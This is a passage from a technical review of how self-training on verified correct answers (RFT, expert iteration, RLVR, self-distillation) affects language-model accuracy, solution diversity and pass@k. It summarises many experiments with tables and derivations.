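Easy problems also make up most of the training set. Suppose the model has a success probability of 0.9 on a third of the problems, 0.3 on another third and 0.01 on the rest. Eight samples per problem then yield an average of 7.2, 2.4 and 0.08 correct answers. If the developer keeps every correct answer, the easy third supplies 74% of the data and the hard third less than 1%. The imbalance can grow as the model improves on the problems it trains on.

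A similar shift happens in RLVR. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a set of competition problems, with eight answers per problem. The share of training weight on problems with at least seven right answers grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two other benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The timing suggests that late training on nearly solved problems does harm, though these two trends don't prove it.

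If the training data leaves out a hard problem, any drop in the model's chance of solving it comes from training on other problems, which changes the weights the model uses for all of them.

### Wrong answers that pass

An imperfect verifier does the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 1% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. Of every 10,000 samples, the verifier would keep 100 correct answers and 198 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the kept answers would be wrong. If the model were correct half the time, only about 2% of the kept answers would be wrong.

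The effect of further training depends on the kind of error the verifier makes, even when the initial error rate is the same. If the verifier errs at random, an ideal first round raises the true success rate to 34% and a second raises it to 96%, because most wrong answers that pass the first check fail the second. If it always accepts the same wrong answers, such as programs that exploit a gap in the unit tests, the true success rate stays at 34% in later rounds because the verifier now approves everything the model produces. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a related finding by Che and colleagues that systematic false positives can cause training to collapse in ways overall error rates don't predict.

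The risk is greater when a model checks its own answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes that such a model can drift toward approving nearly everything, and may be most overconfident about the answers it produces most easily. That would favour common answers whether or not they are right. But bad checking can't explain any narrowing that remains with a perfect verifier, which Song and colleagues also tested.

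### What fine-tuning on correct answers optimizes

The ideal round assumes the model can match its training data. When it can't, the training objective determines which part of the data it fails to match, and that part differs between RFT and RLVR.

Let q be the filtered distribution, which gives each correct answer y probability old(y)/p. Fine-tuning maximizes the average of log new(y) over answers drawn from q. KL(q‖new) is the average of log q(y) minus the average of log new(y), both over q. Training can't change the first term, so raising the average log-likelihood of the kept answers is the same as lowering KL(q‖new), the forward KL divergence. RLVR with a KL penalty instead minimizes the reverse divergence, KL(new‖target), where the target is the RL solution from the ideal case.

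Forward and reverse divergence penalize the loss of a route very differently. Suppose q gives one route 90% and another 10%, and the new model drops the second entirely. The forward divergence is infinite, because the new model gives zero probability to an answer in the data. The reverse divergence is only log(1/0.9), about 0.11. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that this explains why RLVR reduces diversity, since its objective penalizes missing parts of the target only weakly. However, the forward divergence penalizes dropping a route only if an answer in the sample took it.

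Dymetman shows the trade-off with strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A string is correct if its first and last symbols match, so nine of the 27 possible strings are correct, and the base model gets about 35% right. The model being trained predicts each symbol from only the previous one, so it can't use the first symbol to predict the last. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1), reinforcement learning produced a model that put 97% of its probability on the string 000. The model with the lowest forward KL stayed much closer to the filtered distribution, but only 39% of its strings were correct.

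Large language models can use all of the preceding text, so they don't have this limitation. Dymetman cites proofs that even they can't match some filtered distributions, but it is unclear how much this matters for mathematics or code. In a variant of the toy example where the model could represent the filtered distribution exactly, training still collapsed when the penalty was weak, so limited capacity is not the only cause even there.

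A second derivation shows how much attention each problem gets. Since p is the total probability of the correct answers, its gradient (the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest) is

∇p = sum over correct y of ∇new(y) = sum over correct y of new(y) × ∇log new(y).

Dividing by p turns the right-hand side into the average of ∇log new(y) over correct answers, which is RFT's update. The left-hand side becomes ∇p/p, which is ∇log p. So if RFT samples from the current model and gives each problem equal weight, it follows the gradient of log p, while plain reinforcement learning follows the gradient of p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this, and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) reaches a similar result for rejection sampling.

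The result depends on both conditions. With a fixed dataset, it holds only for the first step, and later steps move the model toward the filtered distribution of the older model. If the developer pools all correct answers without balancing them, each problem counts in proportion to its number of successes, which cancels the division by p and gives the gradient of p again. Singh and colleagues partly balance the problems by drawing 32 samples for each and keeping at most ten correct answers, so problems with p above roughly 0.3 count about equally and harder ones count less.

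The table gives the weight that each objective puts on a problem's ∇p. The GRPO column is for very large groups of samples.

| Success probability p | Plain RL | GRPO | log p | log p, estimated from 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 100 | 7.7 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The log p objective therefore gives more weight to hard problems, which should help pass@k at large k. Its gradient, ∇log p, equals the sum of ∇pass@k / k over all k from 1 upward, whereas plain reinforcement learning uses only the first term. But with N samples the weight cannot exceed N, because a problem on which every sample fails adds nothing. At p = 0.01, the weight with eight samples is less than a tenth of its theoretical value. Equal-weight RFT should thus help most with problems that the model solves occasionally, and it gives no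 direct help with problems on which every sample fails.

This weighting applies to problems, and it can make the loss of routes worse. If only one of eight answers is correct, the model trains on that answer alone for the problem. An exact refit would raise the success probability from around 1/8 to 1, which improves coverage, but would leave only one route. This could reconcile the derivation with Xiong and colleagues' finding that training on correct answers alone quickly lowers entropy. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* provides some evidence for the predicted benefit at large k. In seven of eight comparisons, a reinforcement learning method built on the log p objective improved pass@k over the base model.

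### Effects on other problems

The calculations so far describe only the training problems, so they don't settle what happens on the new problems that benchmarks mostly test. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how a limited batch in RLVR suppresses correct routes on one problem and how that change spreads to others.

The analysis starts from the KL-penalized solution, in which every correct route gains probability if the batch is unlimited. With a limited batch of G answers, each route's probability is multiplied by exp(count × weight / (βG)), where count is the number of times the route appears in the batch and weight is its GRPO weight. For a route that doesn't appear, this factor is 1. All probabilities are then divided by a total Z, so a missing route loses probability whenever Z is above 1.

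Suppose a model has two correct routes, A with probability 0.5 and B with 0.1, and one wrong answer with 0.4. A batch of eight contains A five times, the wrong answer three times, and no B. With β = 1, Z is about 1.16 and B's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.086. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.0016. On a hard problem the effect can reverse. If A and B both have probability 0.1 and the batch contains A once and the wrong answer seven times, Z is about 0.81 and B's probability rises to 0.12, because the probability taken from the wrong answer is shared between A and B.

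This suggests that RFT, which Fan and colleagues don't study, behaves differently. RFT gives wrong answers a weight of 0 instead of a negative weight. With those weights in their formula, Z would be above 1 whenever the batch contains a correct answer, so every route missing from the batch would lose probability. In the hard example, B's probability would fall very slightly instead of rising.

The second step, which they call semantic coupling, is that an update on one problem changes the model's answers to others, because all problems share the same weights. In their analysis, the size of this change is proportional to a similarity factor between 0 and 1. If two problems are very similar, a route that the batch reinforced on the first can also crowd out its alternatives on the second. If the similarity is near zero, the second problem is hardly affected, even if the first has collapsed onto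 one route.

High similarity doesn't guarantee harm either. In the analysis, the effect depends on how specific the update is to the reinforced route. If practising one route mostly improves skills that other routes also need, such as arithmetic, several routes can become more likely on a new problem while wrong answers become less likely. But if it mostly strengthens a habit of starting in a particular way, the other routes become less likely. A model could therefore become repetitive on its training problems and still solve more unseen ones, or it could lose coverage on unseen problems that resemble the easy part of its training set.

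To illustrate coupling, Fan and colleagues used a small classifier with four labels: Cat, Dog, Persian and Siamese. They trained it only on Persian inputs and counted both Cat and Persian as correct. It always ended up using only one of these two labels, and which one depended on chance early in training. Larger batches delayed this but didn't prevent it. The classifier also became worse at labelling Siamese inputs, and it did so faster when their features were more like those of Persians. The experiment shows that training on one kind of input can harm performance on another, but the classifier had fixed features and only four possible outputs, so the result doesn't establish how strong the effect is in a language model.

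*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies coupling when the model's own majority answer replaces the verifier. It finds that one kind of coupling drives collapse and another protects against it. However, its theory predicted which runs would collapse no more accurately than a rule that always predicts collapse. For now, we can only find out whether narrowing carries over to new problems by measuring it.

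### How this differs from model collapse

Models that train repeatedly on their own unchecked output lose variety, starting with rare patterns. This is called model collapse. In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on its own output for six generations. Each generation wrote 80 documents, and the next trained on a random 40 of them. The text became increasingly repetitive. When Mitchell instead chose the 40 least repetitive documents each time, the sixth generation used 42% more distinct three-word sequences and a 30% larger vocabulary than the unfiltered chain.

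With unlimited samples and an exact fit, training on unchecked output would change nothing, since new(y) would equal old(y). With finite samples, the model can still lose answers, but it now loses correct ones as easily as wrong ones, and nothing pushes accuracy up. Fresh real data counteracts this loss. In Gilestro's idealized model, adding one new real example per generation maintains about two thirds of the original diversity, and adding ten maintains about 95%, however large the rest of the training set is.

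A verifier also adds outside information, but only about correctness. It favors correct answers over wrong ones in every round, so accuracy can rise where it would drift in unchecked training. It doesn't distinguish between two correct solutions, so chance can remove either of them, as in model collapse. Evidence of model collapse therefore bears on the variety of correct solutions, but it gives no reason to expect accuracy to fall when a model trains on checked answers.

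## What happens over successive rounds of self-training

An early experiment with human-written solutions showed that training can raise accuracy while reducing coverage. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the paper that introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues fine-tuned models for many passes over the same solutions. Single-answer accuracy kept rising, but coverage, the share of test problems solved at least once in 100 samples, peaked within the first few passes and then fell. They needed a model with varied output to generate training data for a verifier, so they trained that model for only two passes.

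Self-generated data seemed to avoid this trade-off. Singh and colleagues' ReST-EM model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, beat its base model at every number of attempts, usually by the widest margin at one attempt. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, found that supervised fine-tuning raised single-answer accuracy but lowered pass@96, while reinforcement learning methods, in which they included expert iteration, improved both. Neither result shows how the variety of solutions changes from one round to the next, which three other studies from 2024 tracked directly.

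### Accuracy rises and then levels off

Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on the solutions supplied with four datasets: GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), MBPP (short Python programs) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions). They then ran up to four rounds of self-training with 50 samples per problem, each round continuing from the previous round's weights. One version, expert iteration, trained only on correct answers. Another used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the correct one more likely relative to the wrong one. A third alternated between the two.

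Expert iteration raised accuracy on GSM8K from 41.6% to 53.9% for LLaMA-2, from 61.8% to 68.9% for Mistral and from 66.4% to 69.1% for Llama 3. On the Python problems, Wu and colleagues report gains of at most 2.4 points. With all three methods, progress slowed or slightly reversed by the fourth or fifth iteration, counting the initial fine-tuning as the first.

The number of samples matters a lot on harder material. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared STaR, which takes one greedy answer per question, with ReST-EM, which they ran with ten sampled answers per question. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. Each round of self-training restarted from the weights before that fine-tuning and included the 1,000 examples in its training data. MedQA is a set of multiple-choice medical questions.

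| Method, test and model size | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, MedQA, 1.5B | 38.1% | 36.0% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| STaR, MedQA, 7B | 62.5% | 61.2% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| ReST-EM, MedQA, 1.5B | 38.1% | 41.6% | 42.8% | 45.5% |
| ReST-EM, MedQA, 7B | 62.5% | 64.2% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| ReST-EM, GSM8K, 1.5B | 64.0% | 69.8% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| ReST-EM, GSM8K, 7B | 83.9% | 88.2% | 90.2% | 90.0% |

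STaR made almost no progress on the medical questions, and most of ReST-EM's gains came in the first two rounds.

When a model judges its own answers, gains run out because training on the answers it accepts can help only while they are more accurate than its answers overall. Song and colleagues measured this gap in accuracy. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model started with 53.2% accuracy on GSM8K and a gap of 4.1 points. For models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the gap shrank almost to nothing within two or three rounds on GSM8K and within four on MATH. Part of the smaller models' first-round gain came from learning to put the answer in the required format.

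This explanation doesn't apply to a perfect verifier, because the gap then equals the model's error rate, which was still large in many of these experiments when progress stopped. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the main bottleneck in that case is falling variety in the model's answers. A model that keeps producing the same kind of correct answer has little new to learn from. But a model can also stop improving because it has learned what the training problems can teach it, or because what it learns from them no longer transfers to the test problems.

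### Solutions become less varied

After each round, Wu and colleagues drew 50 answers per problem from the Mistral model. They measured variety separately among correct and incorrect answers, using distinct n-grams, embedding similarity and, for mathematics, distinct equations. Variety fell on all three measures, in both groups of answers and with all three training methods. Embedding variety fell slightly less with DPO than with expert iteration. A 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model trained on GSM8K with the alternating method also became more accurate and less varied, so the pattern isn't confined to small models.

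Part of the fall in the share of distinct equations among correct answers may be an artefact of the measure, because that share drops as the sample grows. For example, if a model picks each equation at random from ten equally likely ones, ten picks would contain about 6.5 different equations on average (65%), while forty would contain about 9.9 (25%). As a model improves, more of its 50 answers are correct, so the share would fall even if the model chose among correct solutions exactly as before.

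The artefact can't explain the whole decline. The incorrect group shrinks as accuracy rises, which should raise its score, but its score fell too. Embedding similarity also showed a loss of diversity among correct answers, and it doesn't depend on group size in this way because it averages over pairs of answers. The correct solutions therefore probably did become more alike. For the reasons given earlier, none of these measures can show how much of the change was in wording and how much in method.

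Zeng and colleagues followed the same kind of training for longer. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on human solutions for one pass, then ran nine rounds of online RFT on 11,500 MATH problems. When the verifier compared only final answers, the number of distinct equations fell steeply. Pass@K-S, their stricter version of pass@k, rose at first and then declined.

Scoring the steps as well as the answer largely prevented the loss of variety. Zeng and colleagues trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution from −1 to 1. They added the lowest step score to 1 point for a correct final answer or 0 for a wrong one, and kept solutions with a total above 0. A correct answer therefore passes unless its weakest step gets the lowest possible score, and a wrong answer can pass if all its steps score above 0. They suggest that checking answers alone favours uniform reasoning, while checking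 steps selects good solutions of several kinds. Because the rule can rarely exclude a correct answer, some of the extra variety might instead come from training on wrong answers with well-rated steps. In their main comparison, the versions with and without step scores reached nearly the same accuracy on MATH, 23.2% and 23.0%, so the artefact described above probably doesn't explain their difference in variety.

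### Success within many attempts depends on the verifier

The self-judging models in Song and colleagues' experiments show a pattern close to a crossover. With each round, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k rose at small k and fell at large k, on both GSM8K and MATH. When they repeated the GSM8K experiment with other verifiers, pass@k at large k still fell if the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model judged the answers, but not if the answers were checked against reference answers.

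They attribute the loss to wrong answers that the judge accepts. A judge that is usually right can still cause this loss on particular problems. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time and usually gives one plausible wrong answer. The judge accepts that wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 40% of the time, perhaps because the correct reasoning looks unusual. If each round trains the model to match the distribution of accepted answers exactly, the odds of a correct answer halve every round. After three rounds, the success probability is about 0.7%, and the chance of success within 64 attempts has dropped from 96% to 34%. The same judge may still raise the model's average accuracy by doing well on easier problems.

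Replacing the judge with reference answers changes only the verifier, so the result is strong evidence for this explanation. The larger model presumably made fewer mistakes as a judge, but repeated training can exploit whichever mistakes remain, so a better judge isn't necessarily enough.

### Less variety without lower coverage

Song and colleagues' result with reference answers seems to conflict with the falling variety that Wu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues saw, since both groups also checked answers against references. Most of the conflict disappears when the variety of solutions is measured separately from whether the model can solve a problem within many attempts. A model can lose several approaches to a problem and still solve it within many attempts, as happened when Lee, Kim and colleagues counted approaches.

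Zeng and colleagues also report pass@32 in their main comparison, for three ways of running the rounds. The table shows the versions that checked answers only against a reference answer or a set of unit tests. For APPS, a set of programming problems, they used Llama 3 8B instead of Mistral.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@32 | GSM8K pass@32 | APPS pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.0% | 60.8% | 88.5% | 43.5% |
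| ReST-EM: restarts each round | 22.8% | 60.0% | 89.9% | 43.9% |
| Iterative RFT: keeps the weights | 24.2% | 63.4% | 88.9% | 44.3% |
| Online RFT: also keeps the optimizer's state | 23.0% | 57.2% | 88.1% | 45.8% |

In six of the nine comparisons, self-training achieved a higher pass@32 than supervised fine-tuning. The only sizeable loss is online RFT's 3.6 points on MATH, or 18 of the 500 test problems, which could partly be noise. The supervised model in the first row was trained for three passes over the supervised data, while self-training on MATH began after one. If extra passes reduce coverage, as Cobbe and colleagues found, the table could understate how much coverage was lost to self-training.

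Whether a method restarts from the original weights doesn't explain which methods lose coverage. ReST-EM, which does restart, has the highest pass@32 of the three self-training methods on GSM8K, the middle score on MATH and the lowest on APPS. Iterative and online RFT both continue from the previous weights, yet their MATH scores differ by 6.2 points.

The number of rounds doesn't reliably show how much training a model received, because rounds can differ in length. Zeng and colleagues' rounds had 500 steps with 128 examples each, so nine of them used 576,000 examples. Song and colleagues list 2,000 steps with 64 examples each. If that is the length of one round, four and a half of their rounds used as many examples as Zeng and colleagues' nine. The sampling settings don't help explain the conflict either. Song and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 and kept only the most likely tokens,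 which should narrow a model faster than Zeng and colleagues' temperature of 1.0.

The difficulty of the problems may matter more. Song and colleagues used reference answers only on GSM8K and with one model. That test could have detected a large loss of coverage, because the self-judging version did lose coverage on the same problems. But it could easily have missed a small loss on a few hard problems, especially if better formatting raised success rates on the rest. Zeng and colleagues found one clear drop, on MATH, where the model is much weaker.

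These experiments indicate that repeated rounds make correct solutions more alike, even when the verifier is reliable. With a reliable verifier, coverage within about 32 attempts changes little, sometimes rising and sometimes falling, but verifier errors can cause a clear loss. Thirty-two attempts are too few to detect whether a model has lost solutions it used to find once in a thousand tries.

### Expert iteration on formal proofs

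Formal proofs allow a stricter test because a proof checker examines every step, not just the final answer. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check. They started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had been further trained on Lean.

In each round, the model generated four shorter versions of each of about 145,000 proofs. The researchers checked these in Lean and kept the shortest valid version if it was at least 20% shorter than the original. They continued training from the previous round's weights and used the shortened proofs as the next round's starting material. For comparison, they took the model after two rounds and trained it with a variant of GRPO that rewarded the relative reduction in proof length.

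The table shows the average reduction in proof length from one attempt and from the best of 32 attempts. An invalid attempt counts as no reduction. The tests used 194 proofs of miniF2F problems and 75 longer proofs of PutnamBench problems.

| Model | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
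| Round 1 | 33.4% | 67.0% | 5.2% | 22.5% |
| Round 2 | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Round 3 | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning after round 2 | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

Every round of expert iteration raised both the success rate on a single attempt and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt rate far more, but on PutnamBench it lowered the 32-attempt rate below its level after the first round of expert iteration. On miniF2F it left the 32-attempt rate almost unchanged, only 1.4 points below the third round of expert iteration. The evidence that reinforcement learning narrowed the model more than expert iteration did therefore comes mainly from the 75 longer proofs in PutnamBench.

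The more varied expert-iteration model was also useful for shortening proofs. For eight rounds, Gu and colleagues sampled many versions of each proof from the model, kept the shortest valid one and fed it back in. This shortened miniF2F proofs by an average of 87.9% and PutnamBench proofs by 57.2%.

These results contradict the idea that expert iteration must make the best of many attempts worse to make a single attempt better. But the best-of-32 score measures the quality of the best answer, which can improve even if the model fails completely on more problems. The setup also protects against some causes of narrowing, because each round begins with new, shorter proofs and the training material changes as the model improves. Most mathematical self-training reuses the same questions. Three rounds may also be too few for a decline to appear.

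### Which problems account for the gains

Higher accuracy could mean that a model has learned to solve harder problems, or that it more often gives correct answers it could already find. To tell which, Wu and colleagues took the test problems that a later-round Mistral model solved with greedy decoding but the first-round model didn't. They then gave the first-round model up to 64 sampled attempts at each of those problems, and its success rate rose close to 100%. They concluded that later rounds mostly made the model better at selecting correct answers it could already produce.

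The first-round model had already trained on the datasets' own solutions, so this result doesn't show what the original pretrained model could do. The test is also weak on CommonsenseQA because each question has five options, and random guessing would find the right one within 16 attempts 97% of the time. The mathematics and programming results are more informative, although a mathematical answer can still be correct by luck.

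Another limitation is that the experiment shows where most of the improvement came from but not whether coverage fell. It includes problems that the later model gained but leaves out those it lost, and Wu and colleagues didn't report the later models' success within 64 attempts.

The shortage of training data from hard problems, described earlier, may help explain the lack of progress on them. Zhong and colleagues drew ten answers to each of about 8,300 medical questions from their 7-billion-parameter model, and for more than 500 questions all ten were wrong. They also sorted the questions into four levels by the number of correct answers and found that the easiest levels supplied most of the training examples. Sorting the questions this way makes that result almost inevitable, but it does describe what the model trains on.

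Their remedy is to reuse failed attempts. If a failed solution states the correct answer partway through and then moves on to a wrong one, they cut it off at that point and have the model write its final answer. After one round, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MedQA to 44.5%, compared with 41.6% both for ReST-EM and for giving the model the correct answer as a hint, as STaR does. The method can't help when no attempt mentions the right answer. On multiple-choice questions, it may also keep reasoning that mentioned the right option for a bad reason.

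Zhong and colleagues report accuracy but not pass@k, so it is unclear whether the extra examples widen coverage. They do show that what a model can learn from a round depends on both what the model can produce and how the developer collects the answers.

### Performance on other kinds of problems

Repeated rounds can also damage skills that the training problems don't exercise. Wu and colleagues trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on MATH algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Expert iteration and the alternating method lowered accuracy on the algebra problems. DPO raised it but widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels. Wu and colleagues interpret this as progress on simple problems at the expense of complex ones.

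However, the relative gap can widen without a loss on hard problems. It is the difference between accuracy on the easiest and hardest levels, divided by accuracy on the easiest level. If accuracy rises from 40% to 50% on the easiest level and stays at 10% on the hardest, the gap grows from 0.75 to 0.80. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model was also an exception to the pattern, since its accuracy on MATH rose as it trained on GSM8K.

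Zhong and colleagues found a larger decline when they trained a model on one subject and tested it on another. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K math problems with an iterative form of DPO that also trains directly on the correct answers. Its accuracy on MedQA's medical questions was 52.6% after the first round, 48.4% after the second and 41.3% after the third. With their own method of collecting and filtering answers, accuracy stayed between 53.4% and 53.6%. Some of the decline may come from the switch from free-form answers in GSM8K to multiple-choice answers in MedQA, but the comparison shows that repeated training on a narrow subject doesn't have to cause such a decline.

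### Adjusting the sampling as the model changes

If the best settings change during training, a developer can choose them again before each round. Zeng and colleagues' B-STaR method does this for the sampling temperature and for the score that an answer needs to enter the training set. It tries different combinations on a small set of training problems, 600 in the mathematical experiments, and picks the one with the highest average balance score:

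balance score = min(u/n*, 1) × u/n,

where n is the number of answers kept for a problem, u is the number of unique correct ones among them, and n* is a target, which works out at six in the main mathematical experiment. Three unique correct answers and nothing else score 0.5. Six score 1. Six unique correct answers among eight kept score 0.75, because the other two are wrong or repeated. The first factor rewards having enough different correct answers and the second rewards a clean training set. The cap at n* stops easy problems from dominating the average.

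B-STaR began at a temperature of 0.5, when the model was weak and higher temperatures produced too many errors. It raised the temperature to 1.1 by the fifth round and mostly kept it there. It also loosened the score threshold slightly after the first round. These later settings worked badly when used from the start. Online RFT with a fixed temperature of 1.1 and the looser threshold reached only 18.2% on MATH, compared with 23.2% under Zeng and colleagues' default settings and 27.8% for B-STaR.

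B-STaR also improved results at 32 attempts per problem. Its pass@32 on MATH was 67.2%, compared with 62.6% for online RFT with the same step-scoring model and 60.8% for supervised fine-tuning. On the APPS programming problems, unit tests were the only verifier, so B-STaR could adjust only the temperature. Its pass@32 was still 49.3%, compared with 45.8% for online RFT. This supports the earlier argument that sampling settings contribute to narrowing, and it shows that accuracy and coverage can both improve over nine rounds.

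B-STaR's advantage was smaller with a stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 29.2% on MATH at one attempt with B-STaR and 28.2% with ReST-EM and the step-scoring model. Adjusting either setting alone helped less than adjusting both. Temperature made the bigger difference on GSM8K, where adjusting it alone raised accuracy from 46.8% to 53.1%.

### Self-distillation and total collapse

Some newer methods give a model's correct answers to a teacher as examples instead of training on them directly. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies one in which the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that is given one of the model's own correct answers. The model writes an answer without the example, and training moves its probabilities for each token toward the teacher's. This gives feedback on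 every token, while RFT and GRPO score the answer as a whole.

The catch is that the teacher favours answers that resemble its example, and common answers are more likely to serve as examples. In an idealized version with a fixed teacher, Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that the ratio between two correct answers changes from k to

k × exp(d / (1 + β)),

where d is how much more the examples raise the log-probability of the first answer than of the second, on average, and β is the strength of a penalty for leaving the base model. If the first answer starts out three times as likely, d is 0.5 and β is zero, the ratio becomes 4.9. In the ideal case for RFT or KL-penalized reinforcement learning, it would stay at 3. Self-distillation can thus favour common answers even with unlimited samples and perfect optimization.

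In a comparison on multiple-choice science questions in four subjects, with three runs per method, self-distillation scored higher than GRPO with one attempt but lower with 16. For Qwen3-8B, self-distillation averaged 72.7% with one attempt and 78.7% with 16, while GRPO averaged 71.9% and 83.6%. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation averaged 69.1% and 75.5%, while GRPO averaged 62.0% and 84.0%. In biology, going from one attempt to 16 raised the self-distilled Olmo model's score by only 3 points, compared with about 31 points for the GRPO-trained model.

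Scores at 16 attempts are hard to interpret here because varied guesses will often include the right option. Nicolicioiu and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, where a model had to find paths through graphs. Each route passed through a different category of objects, such as birds or fruits, so they could count the routes the model used. The model trained with self-distillation used the fewest categories and failed on harder graphs that required routes other than the easy ones. Showing the teacher more varied examples from other models didn't fix this. Both experiments show that a method using only correct examples can still favor some correct answers over others. They compare methods within continuous training, so they don't show how either method changes a model over separate rounds.

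In the worst case, accuracy itself collapses. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming problems with REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that makes each sampled answer more likely in proportion to its reward. In one 200-step run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within the first 50 steps and then fell almost to zero, although the problems and the objective stayed the same.

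That curve comes from a single run, but Lin saw the same rise and fall in repeated experiments, which consisted of ten consecutive stretches of 20 steps, each starting from the model the previous one produced. At the end, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 11.8% with REINFORCE and 20.7% with GRPO. Both algorithms lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of a typical stretch. Carrying forward the best checkpoint and shortening the next stretch raised REINFORCE's result to 22.2%. Penalties for changing the weights too much didn't prevent the collapse.

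Lin attributes the collapse to excessive optimization, which makes solutions less varied and overwrites general programming skills. Narrowing alone can't cause it, because a model that always gives the same correct program still has a pass@1 of 100%. Like online RFT with pooled answers, REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 follows the gradient of p, and a small enough step in that direction can't lower average accuracy on the training problems. Steps that were too large or batches that were too noisy are therefore probably part of the cause. Expert iteration could suffer from the same instability if each round trains too aggressively, but in the experiments with separate rounds of RFT described above, performance levelled off or declined slightly and never collapsed.

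## Base and trained models compared at large k

Tests with hundreds of attempts per problem can detect losses that the experiments with separate rounds would have missed, though most of these tests use RLVR models. The 2024 DeepSeekMath report found signs of a trade-off between performance with few attempts and performance with many, but only in one instruction-tuned model on two mathematical benchmarks. Yue and colleagues then looked for it across several model families, six reinforcement learning algorithms and three kinds of task.

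### Crossovers in mathematics, code and vision

The mathematics experiments compared four models that had not been instruction-tuned, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with their counterparts in SimpleRL-Zoo. SimpleRL-Zoo is a public collection of models trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The experiments also included two models known for strong results on AIME24, the 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. In the programming and vision tests, the base models had already been instruction-tuned or, in one case, trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

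Yue and colleagues gave both models in a pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer in mathematics. They sampled 128 answers per problem on most mathematical benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME24.

In all three domains, the trained model led at one attempt, but the base model overtook it after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME24, one of the strong trained models led its base model by nearly 30 points at one attempt but fell behind with more attempts.

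The difference comes from problems that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never did. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed. Which problems get solved depends partly on luck, since a model with a 1 in 1,024 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has only a 63% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems with success rates near 100% and the number that the model never solved.

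### Coverage as training continues

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and kept another 821 for testing. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B over 450 steps of GRPO.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
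| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the test problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points while pass@256 fell by 4.4. At 128 problems per step, the model went through the training set about 29 times in 450 steps, so this pattern fits the view that late training on nearly solved problems causes much of the drop in pass@256. The total drop is equivalent to about 43 of the 821 test problems. That is probably too many to be sampling noise, although it comes from a single training run.

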